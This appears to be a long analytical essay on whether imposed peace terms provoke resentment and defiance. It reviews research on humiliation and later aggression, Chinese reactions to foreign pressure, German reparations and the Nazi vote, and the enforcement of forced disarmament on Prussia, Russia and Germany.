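Dafoe and colleagues attribute the results to honour and reputation. After the attack or the collision, respondents gave more weight to punishing China and honouring the dead pilot, but the evidence that they cared more about America's reputation was weaker. A concern for reputation is close to the fear, described by Sechser, that a state which gives in once will face further demands, so it would not count as resentment.

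A demand to close factories may provoke less anger than the attack in the experiment, because it kills nobody. But nonviolent demands can also cause outrage. In the XYZ Affair of 1797–98, French agents demanded bribes from American diplomats as a condition for negotiating, and the American public was furious. Dafoe and colleagues conclude from such cases that coercion is more provocative when it is explicit, public, insulting and intentional. They suggest that this is why governments often make demands privately first.

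Powers and Altman (2023), in *The Psychology of Coercion Failure*, argue that people resist a threat partly because someone is trying to control their choice, and they report survey experiments that support this. If they are right, a state might refuse under threat a limit that it would have accepted in an ordinary bargain.

Barnhart ran experiments to test whether national failures make people more aggressive. American respondents read one of four short accounts of a foreign policy failure or of disrespect towards the United States, or read nothing. Those who read an account supported aggressive policies more. The effect was larger among Democrats, who began less hawkish and moved to roughly the same level as Republicans. In *Roundtable XXIII-48* (Rathbun, Larson and colleagues, 2022), a set of reviews of Barnhart's book, Deborah Larson notes that anger accounted for more of the effect than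 humiliation or shame did. Masterson, another reviewer, adds that the accounts may also have made people feel less secure, which could increase both their humiliation and their support for force.

Most survey respondents will never have to decide whether to go to war, and they face no consequences for giving a tough answer. Renshon partly addressed this problem in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015), which reports an experiment with political and military leaders. Fear of losing status made them more likely to keep putting money into a failing investment, although a sense of power reduced the effect. However, the leaders were not deciding whether to go to war, and they had no cabinet colleagues to argue with them.

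### What states do after a defeat

Historical data avoid this weakness because they record what governments did. But researchers who use them have to assume which events governments found humiliating.

In *Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression*, Barnhart (2017) used a revised dataset of 891 territorial changes between 1816 and 2000, separating land that states lost through coercion from land they gave up voluntarily. She then counted later attempts to take territory by force, treating each pair of states in each year as one observation. According to the article's appendix, *Supplementary Material for Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression*, states attempted such a gain in 0.68 percent of observations in the twenty years after a coerced loss and in 0.21 percent of the others.

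This threefold difference exaggerates the effect, because empires both lose and seize territory more often than small countries do. When Barnhart compared each pair of states only with itself at other times, the odds that a state would try to gain territory were about 1.5 times as high after a coerced loss. Voluntary losses had no such effect. That supports the humiliation theory over prospect theory, although the difference could also arise because a state that gives up land voluntarily probably values it less or gets something in return.

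The result is less secure in other tests. Barnhart compared the twenty years before and after a coerced loss, using 35 cases that did not overlap with other losses or the world wars. Attempted gains were 19 percent more likely after the loss, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.16). For great powers the increase was 48 percent and statistically significant, but it was based on only ten observations.

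The losers seldom attacked the states that had beaten them, which is evidence against the idea that humiliation mainly produces a desire for revenge. Only 8 of 126 attempted gains by major powers targeted the state responsible for the earlier loss, compared with 9 of 46 by other states. Barnhart argues that a second humiliation would be too damaging for a great power, so it looks for an easier victory elsewhere. Prospect theory predicts the opposite, that a state trying to recover a loss will accept more risk.

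France's behaviour after 1871 is Barnhart's main example. Prussia and its allies had defeated France quickly, taken Alsace-Lorraine and proclaimed the German Empire in the palace of Versailles. France paid its reparations early and did not attack Germany. In 1881 it seized Tunisia, encouraged by the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, who wanted to distract it from Alsace-Lorraine. In 1882 Britain occupied Egypt, where France had long-standing interests, and the French government then annexed part of the Congo. Another reviewer, Joseph Parent, observes in Rathbun and colleagues that the other European empires expanded in Africa in much the same way, though only France had lost the Franco-Prussian War. Barnhart replies that countries such as Italy joined in because they feared the humiliation of falling behind. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory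 then predicts expansion both by states that have been humiliated and by states that have not.

Barnhart's 2020 book extends the analysis from territory to disputes of all kinds, from threats to full-scale wars. A state that had lost a war or military dispute was 42 percent more likely to start a conflict in the next ten years than one that had not. The risk rose further if the victor was the weaker side. Kathleen Powers, also a reviewer, doubts that unfinished war aims alone can easily explain this. But a state that has lost to a weaker opponent usually still has the means to fight again, so opportunity could explain the pattern too. In *The Consequences of Defeat* (Barnhart 2021), defeated states also started more disputes than states that had won or fought to a draw, both against their former enemies and against countries uninvolved in the defeat.

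These findings are compatible with the studies showing that long periods of peace follow imposed settlements, because those studies measured peace between the same two opponents. The settlement can last while the loser attacks a third state, as France did when it invaded Tunisia in 1881, ten years after its defeat by Prussia.

Barnhart's data provide evidence of a link between defeat and later aggression, but little evidence about secret rearmament or hidden factories, because none of her outcomes measures whether a state kept the terms of a settlement. A state can be aggressive without breaking those terms, as France was in Africa while it complied with the treaty in Europe.

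The timing of defiance also fits more than one explanation. Barnhart expects a badly weakened state to withdraw and recover before it acts. After the Treaty of Paris of 1856, the Russian foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, said that Russia was "concentrating", and Russia renounced the treaty's Black Sea clauses in 1870. A state that was only waiting for an opportunity would have done the same. Parent objects that the theory is very hard to prove wrong because it allows for protest, withdrawal, prestige projects and war, possibly decades later. Barnhart answers that humiliation can be distinguished from anger, because an apology can satisfy an angry state, while a humiliated one also needs to prove itself. That need would explain why it picks a weak target. She agrees that her methods cannot rule out every alternative explanation.

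### Chinese opinion under American pressure

In *The Impact of Economic Coercion on Public Opinion*, Gueorguiev, McDowell and Steinberg (2020) used experiments in China to study American threats to punish the country unless it changed its currency policy. They considered whether such threats would change how people saw their own economic interests or make them think more as members of a nation. They concluded that economic coercion can reduce support for the change the coercer wants. The threat would then make it harder for a Chinese government to concede, even if some citizens would have benefited from the change.

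The nearest evidence on technology comes from Steinberg and Tan's *Public Responses To Foreign Protectionism* (2022), which reports three survey experiments conducted in China between 2019 and 2021, during the trade war with the United States. Reading about American protectionism reduced respondents' support for trade, and parallel experiments on technology cooperation produced the same result. Respondents partly wanted to retaliate against the United States, but they also became less favourable to trade in general, which Steinberg and Tan call generalised reciprocity. They found further support in Argentina.

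Someone who becomes less keen on foreign trade or technology cooperation may favour greater self-reliance, which would help a state evade denial. But these experiments concern tariffs, currencies and cooperation, all milder than an order to give up equipment, so applying the results to such an order is a large extrapolation. The effect seems likely to be in the same direction, but these results don't show how large it would be.

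It is also uncertain whether public opinion has much effect on Chinese policy. Gueorguiev notes in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* that censorship and restrictions on polling make opinion in China hard to measure, and that many scholars doubt it influences an authoritarian government. Beijing's retaliation against American chip controls, for example, could stem from a calculation about bargaining power and have nothing to do with popular anger.

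### The century of humiliation

Chinese schools and museums teach that foreign powers humiliated the country for about a hundred years, from the First Opium War of 1839–42 to the Communist victory in 1949. Britain won that war, took Hong Kong, opened five Chinese ports to its merchants and made China pay 21 million silver dollars. In 1895 Japan took Taiwan. The Boxer Protocol of 1901, which foreign powers imposed after putting down an anti-foreign uprising, required China to pay 450 million taels of silver in reparations over 39 years. It also made China demolish the forts guarding the sea route to Beijing and banned it from importing arms for two years.

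China has emphasised the story of its national humiliation more at some times than at others. Masterson points out that the slogan "never forget national humiliation" became popular only in 1915, when Japan presented China with the Twenty-One Demands for economic and political control. The First Opium War had begun more than seventy years earlier. Under Mao Zedong, textbooks gave more attention to class struggle and revolutionary victory than to humiliation. The Communist Party changed the emphasis after it crushed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, and its patriotic education campaign of the 1990s filled textbooks, museums and memorial sites with accounts of foreign aggression. A Patriotic Education Law took effect in 2024. Many Chinese cities sound sirens every 18 September, the anniversary of Japan's 1931 attack in Manchuria.

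Scholars disagree about whether this history drives Chinese policy or is used to justify it. Wang, in *Never Forget National Humiliation* (2012), argues that it shapes how Chinese people and their leaders interpret foreign pressure. Barnhart also describes China as having internalised a sense of humiliation. If they are right, Chinese leaders would compare a demand to give up industrial capacity with the nineteenth-century treaties, and might refuse it even if refusing did China serious harm.

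Powers is more doubtful and suggests that another unifying national story could produce the same assertive policy. Humiliation would then be only one way of expressing nationalism. Majeed, in *Does national humiliation explain why wars break out?*, also stresses that national humiliation is a story as well as a feeling. Governments can choose which parts of that story to tell.

China's border settlement with Russia supports the sceptics. Russia took roughly a million square kilometres from China in the nineteenth century, under treaties that Chinese historians call unequal. In agreements of 1991 and 2004, Beijing settled the border and left nearly all of that land with Russia. Beijing refuses any such compromise over Taiwan. Both losses belong to the century of humiliation, so the memory of humiliation cannot by itself explain why China tries to reverse only one.

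Chinese leaders have also encouraged anger in one crisis and restrained it in another. When American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and killed three people, the authorities allowed large protests. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001 and the Chinese pilot died, they prevented protests and released the American crew after eleven days. Weiss argues in *Powerful Patriots* (2014) that Beijing permits protests when it wants to show resolve and stops them when it wants room to compromise.

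Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes that Beijing often says popular nationalism limits its ability to compromise, even though it has extensive power to control opinion. Beijing has a reason to exaggerate, because a government that seems unable to concede may get a better offer. But even an insincere appeal to past wrongs can constrain the government that makes it. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied Chinese opinion using two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment, and argue in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* that leaders who invoke foreign provocations face more public disapproval if they then fail to act tough. Chinese leaders can avoid some of that disapproval by saying nothing about a demand, which is much easier if the other side made it privately.

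## Did reparations ruin Germany and bring Hitler to power?

Reparations were a heavy burden on Germany after the First World War, but it could probably have paid more than it did. The loans it took out to pay them left it very vulnerable to the Depression. Their part in Hitler's rise is harder to measure. The Nazi Party won 2.6 percent of the vote in 1928, nine years after the Treaty of Versailles, and 37 percent in July 1932, when nearly a third of German workers were unemployed. Anger at the treaty may have helped the party win votes because of unemployment, but it cannot by itself explain why the party's support grew when it did.

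### The bill and what Germany paid

In the treaty, Germany accepted responsibility for the damage the Allies had suffered, but the Allies had not yet agreed on a sum. In April 1921 their Reparation Commission set it at 132 billion gold marks, or about 31 billion dollars. A gold mark was worth as much gold as the German mark before the war. The total was more than two and a half times what Germany produced in 1913.

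The Reparation Commission's *Schedule of payments, May 5, 1921* divided Germany's debt into 12 billion gold marks of A bonds, 38 billion of B bonds and 82 billion of C bonds. Each year Germany had to pay 2 billion gold marks plus 26 percent of the value of its exports. Each issued bond required an annual payment of 6 percent of its face value, mostly interest. The Commission would issue the C bonds only when Germany's payments were large enough to cover them.

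annual charge on the A and B bonds = 6% × 50 billion = 3 billion

annual charge on all three series = 6% × 132 billion = 7.9 billion

Germany would have needed exports of just under 4 billion marks to cover the A and B bonds, and almost 23 billion to cover everything. In 1929, its best year of the decade, it exported about 15 billion.

The economic historian Ritschl writes in *The German Transfer Problem, 1920-1933* that diplomats let the Germans know they would probably never have to pay the C bonds. The large total pleased voters in London and Paris. It also protected the Allies against a strong German recovery, because the Commission could have issued some of the C bonds well before exports reached 23 billion. German leaders therefore had some reason to expect that growth would bring further demands, which is a financial version of the commitment problem.

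The Allies changed the terms twice. The Dawes Plan of 1924 rescheduled the payments without formally cutting the debt. Germany would pay 1 billion marks in the first year, rising to 2.5 billion by the fifth. The Young Plan of 1929 spread the payments over 59 years. Their present value, the sum that would cover them all if invested at the start, was about 37 billion marks. President Hoover arranged a one-year suspension in 1931, and a conference at Lausanne ended reparations in July 1932. Germany still owed the foreign loans it had raised under the two plans, and West Germany settled these in 1953.

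An early tally by the Reparation Commission, reported in *Time*, credits Germany with 8.4 billion gold marks, of which only 2 billion was cash and the rest was goods and seized property. Hantke and Spoerer (2010), in *The imposed gift of Versailles*, count another 8.9 billion for the fiscal years 1924 to 1929, and Ritschl's figures add just under 3 billion for 1930 to 1932. The total is about 20 billion, or 15 percent of the announced total and 40 percent of the A and B bonds. Other estimates differ widely, and Ritschl puts their median at around 30 billion.

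### The transfer problem

A government that owes reparations has to collect the money from its taxpayers and then turn it into foreign currency. The country can get foreign currency by exporting more than it imports, selling foreign assets or borrowing. Economists call the difficulty of the second step the transfer problem. In 1929 the British economist John Maynard Keynes and the Swedish economist Bertil Ohlin debated how serious it was.

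Suppose Germany exports goods worth 100 and imports goods worth 100, and has to pay France 20 a year. The government raises the 20 in taxes, so Germans have 20 less to spend. If a fifth of that reduction falls on imports, they buy 4 less from abroad. The French have 20 more to spend, and if a fifth of it goes on German goods, they buy 4 more. Germany now exports 104 and imports 96. Its surplus is 8, which is 12 short of the 20 it has to pay.

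Keynes thought Germany would have to close such a gap by cutting wages to make its exports cheaper. If Germany cut export prices by 10 percent and foreigners bought 24 percent more, exports would bring in 104 × 1.24 × 0.9 = 116 and the surplus would reach 20. But if foreigners bought only 5 percent more, exports would bring in about 98 and the surplus would shrink to 2. Keynes feared that foreign demand might respond this weakly, and that the necessary wage cuts would be politically impossible.

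Ohlin replied that Keynes had underestimated how much reparations shift spending power from the payer to the recipient. Suppose Germany pays 20, and each side spends half of any change in its income on the other's goods. German imports then fall by 10 and exports rise by 10, which gives Germany its surplus of 20 without any change in prices. Lower spending at home would also free German workers and factories to produce for export.

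Germany's experience in the 1920s could not settle the argument, because Germany borrowed the foreign currency it needed to pay reparations. Ohlin thought no lasting trade surplus had appeared because the loans kept German spending high. A surplus did appear once lending dried up. According to Ritschl, it was 3.6 billion marks in 1931, before interest on Germany's foreign debt, which was more than the Young Plan's annual payments of about 2 billion. But exports were falling that year, so the surplus came from a steeper fall in imports, and a quarter of German workers were unemployed. A transfer of this size was possible, but a democratic government could hardly have kept it up in that way for decades.

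### Could Germany have paid more?

Keynes resigned from the British delegation to the peace conference in 1919 and later that year published *The Economic Consequences of the Peace*, which argued that the Allies were demanding more than Germany could pay. He predicted that any attempt to collect it would bring hunger, political chaos and another war. He estimated that Germany could pay at most about 2 billion pounds, or 40 billion gold marks. The A and B bonds exceeded this limit by a quarter, and the full 132 billion was more than three times the limit. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the C bonds count.

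The French economist Étienne Mantoux answered Keynes in *The Carthaginian Peace* (1946). He pointed out that Nazi Germany had extracted enormous resources from occupied Europe, and concluded that after 1918 the Germans had lacked the will to pay and the Allies the determination to make them. Ritschl thinks Mantoux was essentially right, but adds that the Allied governments of the 1920s could not have imagined using Nazi methods. Mantoux's comparison is therefore better evidence of how much an economy can yield under a brutal occupation than of how much a country with its own government will hand over.

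German public debt was also less unusual than the size of the bill suggests. Including the A and B bonds, it came to about 147 percent of the country's 1913 output. The equivalent figures in 1920 were 144 percent for Britain and 135 percent for France. But Britain and France owed much more of their debt to their own citizens. When the Allies considered selling the reparations bonds to investors, they concluded that the market would probably buy no more than the A bonds. Investors apparently did not expect Germany to pay the rest, whether or not it could.

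Ritschl explains this with the theory of sovereign debt, in which a government compares the cost of paying with what its creditors could do if it stopped, such as restricting trade, refusing new loans or seizing property. The Allies had already confiscated Germany's overseas assets, including patents and brand names, so they had less left to threaten. They wanted both to weaken Germany and to collect money from it, but weakening it made the money harder to collect.

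France had much better conditions for paying its five-billion-franc indemnity after 1871 than Germany had for paying reparations. The indemnity equaled about a fifth of France's annual output. Relative to German output, the A bonds alone were roughly as heavy a burden, and the A and B bonds together were about five times as heavy. The French government sold bonds to the public, and many French investors bought them by selling foreign securities they already owned. France could therefore obtain much of the foreign money without building up a large export surplus. German troops also left French territory in stages as the money arrived, which gave France a reason to pay early. The Allies used a similar incentive in 1929, when they offered to withdraw their remaining troops early if Germany accepted the Young Plan.

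The German government tried to put its finances in order before it knew how much it would owe in reparations. In 1920 it centralised tax collection and raised rates, and inflation slowed. Ritschl (2012), in *Reparations, Deficits, and Debt Default*, argues that the effort collapsed late that year, when news leaked that the Allies would demand far more than the public expected. People delayed paying their taxes, revenue fell, the government created money to cover the shortfall, and inflation returned. He admits elsewhere that this account is partly speculative. Other historians blame a struggle between German interest groups over who should pay the taxes.

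Germany's finances were in poor shape in any case. By March 1921 the government had a deficit of 6 billion gold marks, about a sixth of annual national income, according to the University of Oregon's *The Burden of Reparations*. To pay the first billion in reparations that year, the government sold paper marks for foreign currency, which weakened the mark further.

Marks is more critical of Germany in *The Myths of Reparations*. She argues that Germany could easily have paid 50 billion marks but defaulted repeatedly to undermine the treaty, according to *World War I reparations*, an encyclopaedia article that summarises her work. Germany met its obligations in full in 1921, while Allied troops occupied its customs posts, but after they left it made no more cash payments until 1924. If enforcement made the difference, opportunity explains the default better than resentment does. But the mark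 was also collapsing in 1922, so Germany would have found cash payments harder even if the troops had stayed.

### The Ruhr occupation

On 11 January 1923, after the creditors declared Germany in default, France and Belgium sent troops into the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel district. The French prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, wanted security for France as well as money, according to an article on the news site Portside. The German government called on people in the Ruhr not to cooperate, and supported them and their employers largely with newly printed money. Inflation ran out of control. When Germany introduced a new currency that November, one new mark replaced a trillion old ones.

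People who delayed paying their taxes kept the money, so the earlier delays are not evidence of resentment in the strict sense. The resistance in the Ruhr is better evidence, since Germans bore unemployment and the ruin of their savings. But their government could also hope that a costly occupation would make France accept less. The government ended the resistance in September, when it could no longer afford it, which suggests its willingness to suffer had a limit.

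France did not gain much either. Time's report puts French and Belgian seizures in the Ruhr at about 600 million gold marks, less than Germany paid in 1925 alone, when its mines were not occupied. Both sides had found the confrontation expensive, and they accepted the Dawes Plan in 1924.

### Paying with borrowed money

The Dawes Plan allowed Germany to pay reparations without earning the foreign currency. Its "transfer protection" rule required Germany's central bank to provide foreign currency for private debts before reparations. Suppose the bank could spare 3 billion marks' worth of foreign currency. If Germany borrowed more and interest on private loans rose from 1 billion to 2 billion, the amount left for reparations would fall from 2 billion to 1 billion.

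American banks could lend with little fear of reparations, and the German government had a reason to encourage them. Ritschl quotes an internal foreign ministry memorandum that sets out this reasoning explicitly. German officials also expected that American bankers with money at stake in Germany would become allies against reparations. The government gave foreign loans tax privileges, and cities spent much of the money on housing, stadiums and other projects that earned no foreign currency. Private foreign debt reached 31 billion marks in 1929. The historian Stephen Schuker called the result "American reparations to Germany", because Germany later defaulted on many of these loans.

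The Young Plan removed most of the protection for private lenders. Reparations would now come before private debts after a short delay, so lending to Germany became riskier. Net long-term lending from abroad fell by about three-quarters in 1929, and the government had to raise taxes and cut spending just as the world economy turned down. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, imposed much of this austerity by emergency decree. By mid-1931, Germany's private foreign debts and reparations together nearly equalled its annual output, which was shrinking.

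In Ritschl's account, reparations worsened the Depression mainly through the borrowing they encouraged and the loss of credit that followed, but they were not its only cause. In his 2012 study, he estimates that the austerity measures had little effect on total output, and finds that rising real wages did more damage because they discouraged employers from hiring. He also simulates what would have happened if Germany had earned the money for reparations in the 1920s rather than borrowed it. In the simulation, Germany suffers a severe slump in the middle of the decade and a milder one after 1929. This result is rough because the simulation assumes that imports rise and fall in a simple way with income.

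After reparations had ended, Hitler's government also defaulted on Germany's long-term foreign loans from private creditors, in stages from 1933. Ritschl attributes this partly to the collapse of world trade and the gold standard, which had left Germany with less to lose by breaking the terms. The default therefore fits the opportunity explanation well. Ritschl also doubts that a right-wing government without the Nazis would have behaved very differently.

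### What the army limits saved

The treaty also limited Germany's armed forces to 115,000 men, which saved the government money. Hantke and Spoerer tried to estimate the savings by asking what Germany would have spent on its forces if the Allies had dropped both the limits and reparations after 1923. Germany spent 0.9 percent of its output on the military in 1928, down from 3.3 percent in 1912, even though it was secretly evading some of the limits.

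Hantke and Spoerer's first scenario assumes that Germany's neighbours would have regarded it as peaceful. Britain and France spent a share of output on their forces that was about 17 percent lower in 1928 than in 1912, so the scenario applies the same reduction to Germany. In the second scenario, the neighbours feel threatened and German spending returns to its 1912 share.

| 1924–29 | Peaceful scenario | Arms-race scenario |
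|---|---|---|
| Military spending without the limits, share of output | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| Extra military spending avoided | 7.8 billion marks | 10.3 billion marks |
| Reparations paid | 8.9 billion marks | 8.9 billion marks |
| Net effect of the two terms | Cost of 1.1 billion marks | Saving of 1.4 billion marks |

If military orders had stimulated the economy and raised tax revenue, the cost in the peaceful scenario would be 1.6 billion, and the saving in the other scenario would be 0.6 billion. Either way, reparations and the military limits together cost the budget much less than reparations alone. This result depends on the assumption that a poorer, democratic Germany would have armed itself about as heavily as its neighbours. If it had chosen a smaller army anyway, the limits would have saved it less.

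The saving also did nothing to solve the transfer problem, because an army spends most of its money at home. Few Germans seem to have noticed the saving. Hantke and Spoerer found that people hardly discussed it in the later 1920s. The treaty could therefore cost the budget relatively little and still cause great anger, especially as many Germans regarded the small army as an insult.

### How the Nazi vote grew

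The crisis of 1923 gave Hitler his first national attention. He tried to seize power in Munich that November and failed. The New European's *A killing that built a Nazi myth* describes how the Nazis also made a martyr of Albert Leo Schlageter, a saboteur whom the French had shot near Düsseldorf in May 1923. In May 1924 a list that included Nazi candidates won 6.5 percent of the vote. Its share fell to 3 percent in December, and the Nazis did even worse in 1928.

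The party's great gains came during the Depression. The figures for unemployment and payments in the table are from Ritschl.

| | May 1928 | September 1930 | July 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi share of the vote | 2.6% | 18.3% | 37.3% |
| Unemployment, average for the year | 7.7% | 17.2% | 31.5% |
| Reparations paid during the year | 2.0 billion marks | 1.7 billion marks | 0.2 billion marks |

Annual payments roughly doubled between 1925 and 1928, while support for the Nazis remained small. The Nazi vote then grew as payments fell, and was at its highest in any free election three weeks after the Lausanne conference. The size of the payments is thus a poor predictor of the Nazi vote. It is also an imperfect measure of resentment, since Germans could have resented the treaty's other terms or the prospect of paying for another 59 years.

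Voters had a more direct chance to reject the terms in December 1929. The Nazis and the conservative nationalists forced a referendum on a law that would have repudiated the Young Plan and threatened prison for ministers who signed it. Only about 14 percent of eligible voters supported it, far short of the half required. The vote does not measure how widespread resentment of the treaty was, because many Germans who hated it may have thought open defiance was too dangerous, but it suggests that few would risk acting on their resentment before the Depression became severe. The campaign still brought Hitler publicity and respectable allies.

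Hitler later combined the two grievances by telling voters that Germany could not recover until the Young Plan and the Treaty of Versailles were gone, so people could blame the treaty when they lost their jobs. Ritschl cites research that found his largest gains in support were among members of the lower middle class who feared unemployment and poverty, not among the unemployed themselves.

The Nazi share of the vote fell to 33 percent in November 1932. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor in January 1933, after conservative politicians had persuaded themselves that they could control him. Explaining the Nazi vote therefore explains only part of how Hitler came to power.

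### What comparisons between districts can measure

Economists and political scientists have compared places within Germany to learn what increased the Nazi vote. In *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2021) used results from about 1,000 districts and 100 cities in the four elections between 1930 and 1933. They found that the party did better where governments had cut spending and raised taxes more. An increase in austerity of one standard deviation, a measure of how much places vary, was associated with a Nazi vote about 2 to 5 percentage points higher.

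Places with deep cuts might have had worse economies to begin with, so Galofré-Vilà and colleagues compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of a state border. These districts had similar local economies but different budgets, because each state set its policy for the state as a whole. The link with austerity remained. The researchers also found higher death rates where austerity was harsher, which suggests that the cuts caused hardship even if Ritschl is right that they had little effect on total output.

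In *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (2022), Doerr, Gissler and colleagues studied the collapse of Danat, one of Germany's largest banks, in July 1931. They found that Nazi support rose more in cities with greater exposure to the bank, especially those with a history of antisemitism. Nazi propaganda had targeted Danat's Jewish manager. Dresdner, another large bank, also collapsed, but the Nazis had not attacked it in this way, and the researchers found that the party gained few additional votes in cities exposed to it. Voters seem to have reacted more strongly when the party gave them someone to blame for their losses.

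Brey and Facchini (2023) found that the fall in German exports also increased the Nazi vote indirectly, by hurting farming areas. The increase was especially large where Jewish traders handled much of the business between farms and towns.

Two studies come closer to measuring national grievance, though they examine the effects of the war itself, not of the peace terms. *War and Nationalism* (De Juan, Haass and colleagues, 2023) compared counties by the proportion of their military casualties who had died. That proportion depended partly on where a county's soldiers happened to fight, so it had little to do with the county's politics before the war. The vote for nationalist parties, including the Nazis, was 2.6 points higher in counties with above-median death rates, and civilians, not veterans, accounted for the difference. Koenig's *Loose Cannons* found that places with more veterans moved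 from left to right. The two results are compatible because the first study measures how deadly the war was and the second how many veterans a place had.

Comparing districts cannot detect an influence that was equally strong in all of them. Suppose the Nazis would have won 10 percent of the vote without the treaty or austerity. Anger at the treaty adds 15 points in every district, and harsh austerity adds another 4 in one of them. The party wins 29 percent in that district and 25 percent in its neighbour. The 4-point difference correctly measures the effect of austerity, but it would be the same if the treaty had added nothing.

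If voters blamed spending cuts on reparations, part of the measured local effect of austerity also depended on the treaty. Some historians think Brüning accepted the hardship from these cuts partly to convince the Allies that Germany could not pay. Ritschl argues instead that the loss of foreign credit left Brüning little choice. On either view, reparations indirectly account for some of the local effect of austerity, and the district studies do not separate out that part.

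Researchers could learn more by comparing places that the terms affected differently. The Ruhr, for example, was occupied, and the Nazis won a smaller share of the vote there than nationally in July 1932. But the Ruhr also had many Catholics and industrial workers, who tended to support the Catholic Centre Party or the left for other reasons. A convincing test would compare the Ruhr with similar places that were not occupied, which none of the studies above does.

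Comparing countries can reveal the effects of influences that all Germans shared. De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke studied interwar elections in many countries for *Right Wing Political Extremism in the Great Depression* (2012). They found that the Depression increased support for far-right parties most in countries that had lost the First World War, had little experience of democracy before 1914 or already had such parties in parliament. This supports the idea that defeat made an economic crisis more dangerous. However, the few defeated countries differed from the others in many ways. All of them also had treaties imposed on them, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of harsh terms from the effect of losing.

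## How long did forced disarmament of great powers last?

Forced disarmament lasted about four and a half years in Prussia after 1808, fourteen and a half in Russia after 1856 and fifteen in Germany after 1920. Each state openly broke the limits once the powers that had imposed them were unable or unwilling to fight to enforce them. The limits still had large effects while they lasted. In Germany, inspectors oversaw the destruction of most of the army's weapons, and secret rearmament replaced only a small part of them before Hitler took power in 1933.

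| | Prussia | Russia | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | 42,000 soldiers and no militia, for ten years | No navy or naval arsenals on the Black Sea, with no end date | 100,000 soldiers and 15,000 sailors; no tanks, submarines, military aircraft or poison gas; no end date |
| Who checked | French garrisons and diplomats | Foreign consuls and diplomats | Allied inspectors until January 1927, then military attachés and spies |
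| Main evasion | Passing recruits through the army in rotation | Very little | Hidden weapons, illegal training and weapons work abroad |
| What ended the limits | Napoleon's defeat in Russia | France's defeat by Prussia | Open rearmament, which the Allies did not resist |
| Time in force | September 1808 to early 1813 | Spring 1856 to October 1870 | January 1920 to March 1935 |

### Prussia under Napoleon

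Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806 and took about half its territory the following year. French troops stayed in three fortresses on the Oder so they could respond quickly if Prussia broke the 1808 limits on its army, but France had no inspectors to count Prussian recruits.

The limit applied only to the number of men under arms at one time, so Prussian companies sent a few trained soldiers home each month and replaced them with recruits, a practice known as the Krümper system. A company that replaced five men a month would train 60 extra men a year without growing. Historians once estimated that the system produced about 150,000 reserves, but later estimates are roughly 30,000 to 40,000.

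Prussia tried to rearm faster in 1811, when France and Russia were preparing for war. It called up reserves and strengthened its fortresses until Napoleon told it to stop. King Frederick William III gave in and dismissed General Blücher, a leading advocate of resistance. In February 1812 the king agreed to supply 20,000 troops for the French invasion of Russia.

Napoleon lost most of his army in the 1812 invasion of Russia. On 30 December General Yorck, who commanded the Prussian contingent, made a truce with the Russians without the king's permission. The king allied with Russia in February 1813 and declared war on France in March. By August Prussia had more than 250,000 men under arms, most of them conscripts and militia raised since the break. The reserves Prussia had trained in secret helped train and lead this army, but they were only a small part of it.

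### The Black Sea clauses

The Treaty of Paris limited both the Russian and Ottoman navies on the Black Sea, but the terms were much harsher for Russia because the Ottomans could keep a fleet in the Mediterranean and bring it through the straits in wartime. Compliance was easy to check because it is hard to build a battle fleet without foreign consuls noticing the shipyards. Russia mostly complied, although it subsidised a merchant steamship company whose ships could have carried troops in a war.

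Enforcement depended on an alliance of Britain, France and Austria, which promised in April 1856 to treat any breach of the peace treaty as a cause for war. By 1870 they were unlikely to act on that promise. France and Austria had fought each other in 1859, Prussia had beaten Austria in 1866, and Prussian armies were now deep inside France. Britain objected when Russia renounced the clauses that October, but it had no ally on the continent to fight alongside it.

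At a conference in London in January 1871, the powers declared that no state could release itself from a treaty without the consent of the others. In March they consented to Russia's rejection of the Black Sea clauses, which they found easier to accept because Russia had promised to keep the rest of the treaty. They also gave the Ottoman sultan the right to open the straits to friendly warships in peacetime.

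### Inspecting Germany

The limits on Germany went much further. Part V of the Treaty of Versailles abolished conscription and the General Staff, the army's central planning body, and closed every arms factory that the Allies had not approved. It also required soldiers to enlist for twelve years, so that Germany could not copy Prussia's method of passing recruits through a small army. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, identifies the treaty's lack of controls on German military spending as an important gap. The French commander, Marshal Ferdinand Foch, had wanted such controls, and without them Germany invested heavily in military research.

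The treaty let Allied inspectors go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked. According to Tanner, about 400 officers and 1,000 other staff carried out 33,381 inspections. Germany bore the costs. *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, an annotated text of the treaty from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, puts the amount charged through the reparations accounts at about 29 million gold marks, a tiny sum compared with reparations themselves.

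Inspections on this scale still had serious weaknesses. Burns and Urquidi explain in *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) that the treaty came into force nearly seven months after Germany signed it. In the meantime, hundreds of thousands of weapons passed into civilian hands, and Germany destroyed others without supervision. The inspectors therefore had no reliable starting figure to compare with what they found.

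The inspectors also had to decide case by case what counted as war material, which the treaty did not define. Factories could use the same nitrogen compounds to make fertiliser or gunpowder, and almost the same machines to make sporting or military rifles.

Many Germans obstructed the inspections. Liaison officers delayed visits or failed to turn up, and crowds stoned Allied cars in two Bavarian towns in 1922. General Morgan, a British inspector, recalled that soldiers had thrown hot soup over his colleagues, according to *Disarming Germany* (1925), an anti-German editorial in the Patea & Waverley Press, a New Zealand newspaper. The inspectors paid informers up to 2.5 percent of the value of any hidden weapons they helped to find. The inspectors found 600 hidden gun barrels in one factory in Saxony.

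Germany complied faster when the Allies made specific threats. In May 1921 they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, and by the autumn Germany had met most of the military terms. But when France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923 over reparations, Germany stopped cooperating and inspections ceased for almost two years. In January 1925 the Allies postponed their withdrawal from the area around Cologne because an inspection had found continuing violations. The arms company Krupp began demolishing its great gun-making plants that October. Better relations also helped, since Germany and its former enemies were then concluding the Locarno agreements on their borders.

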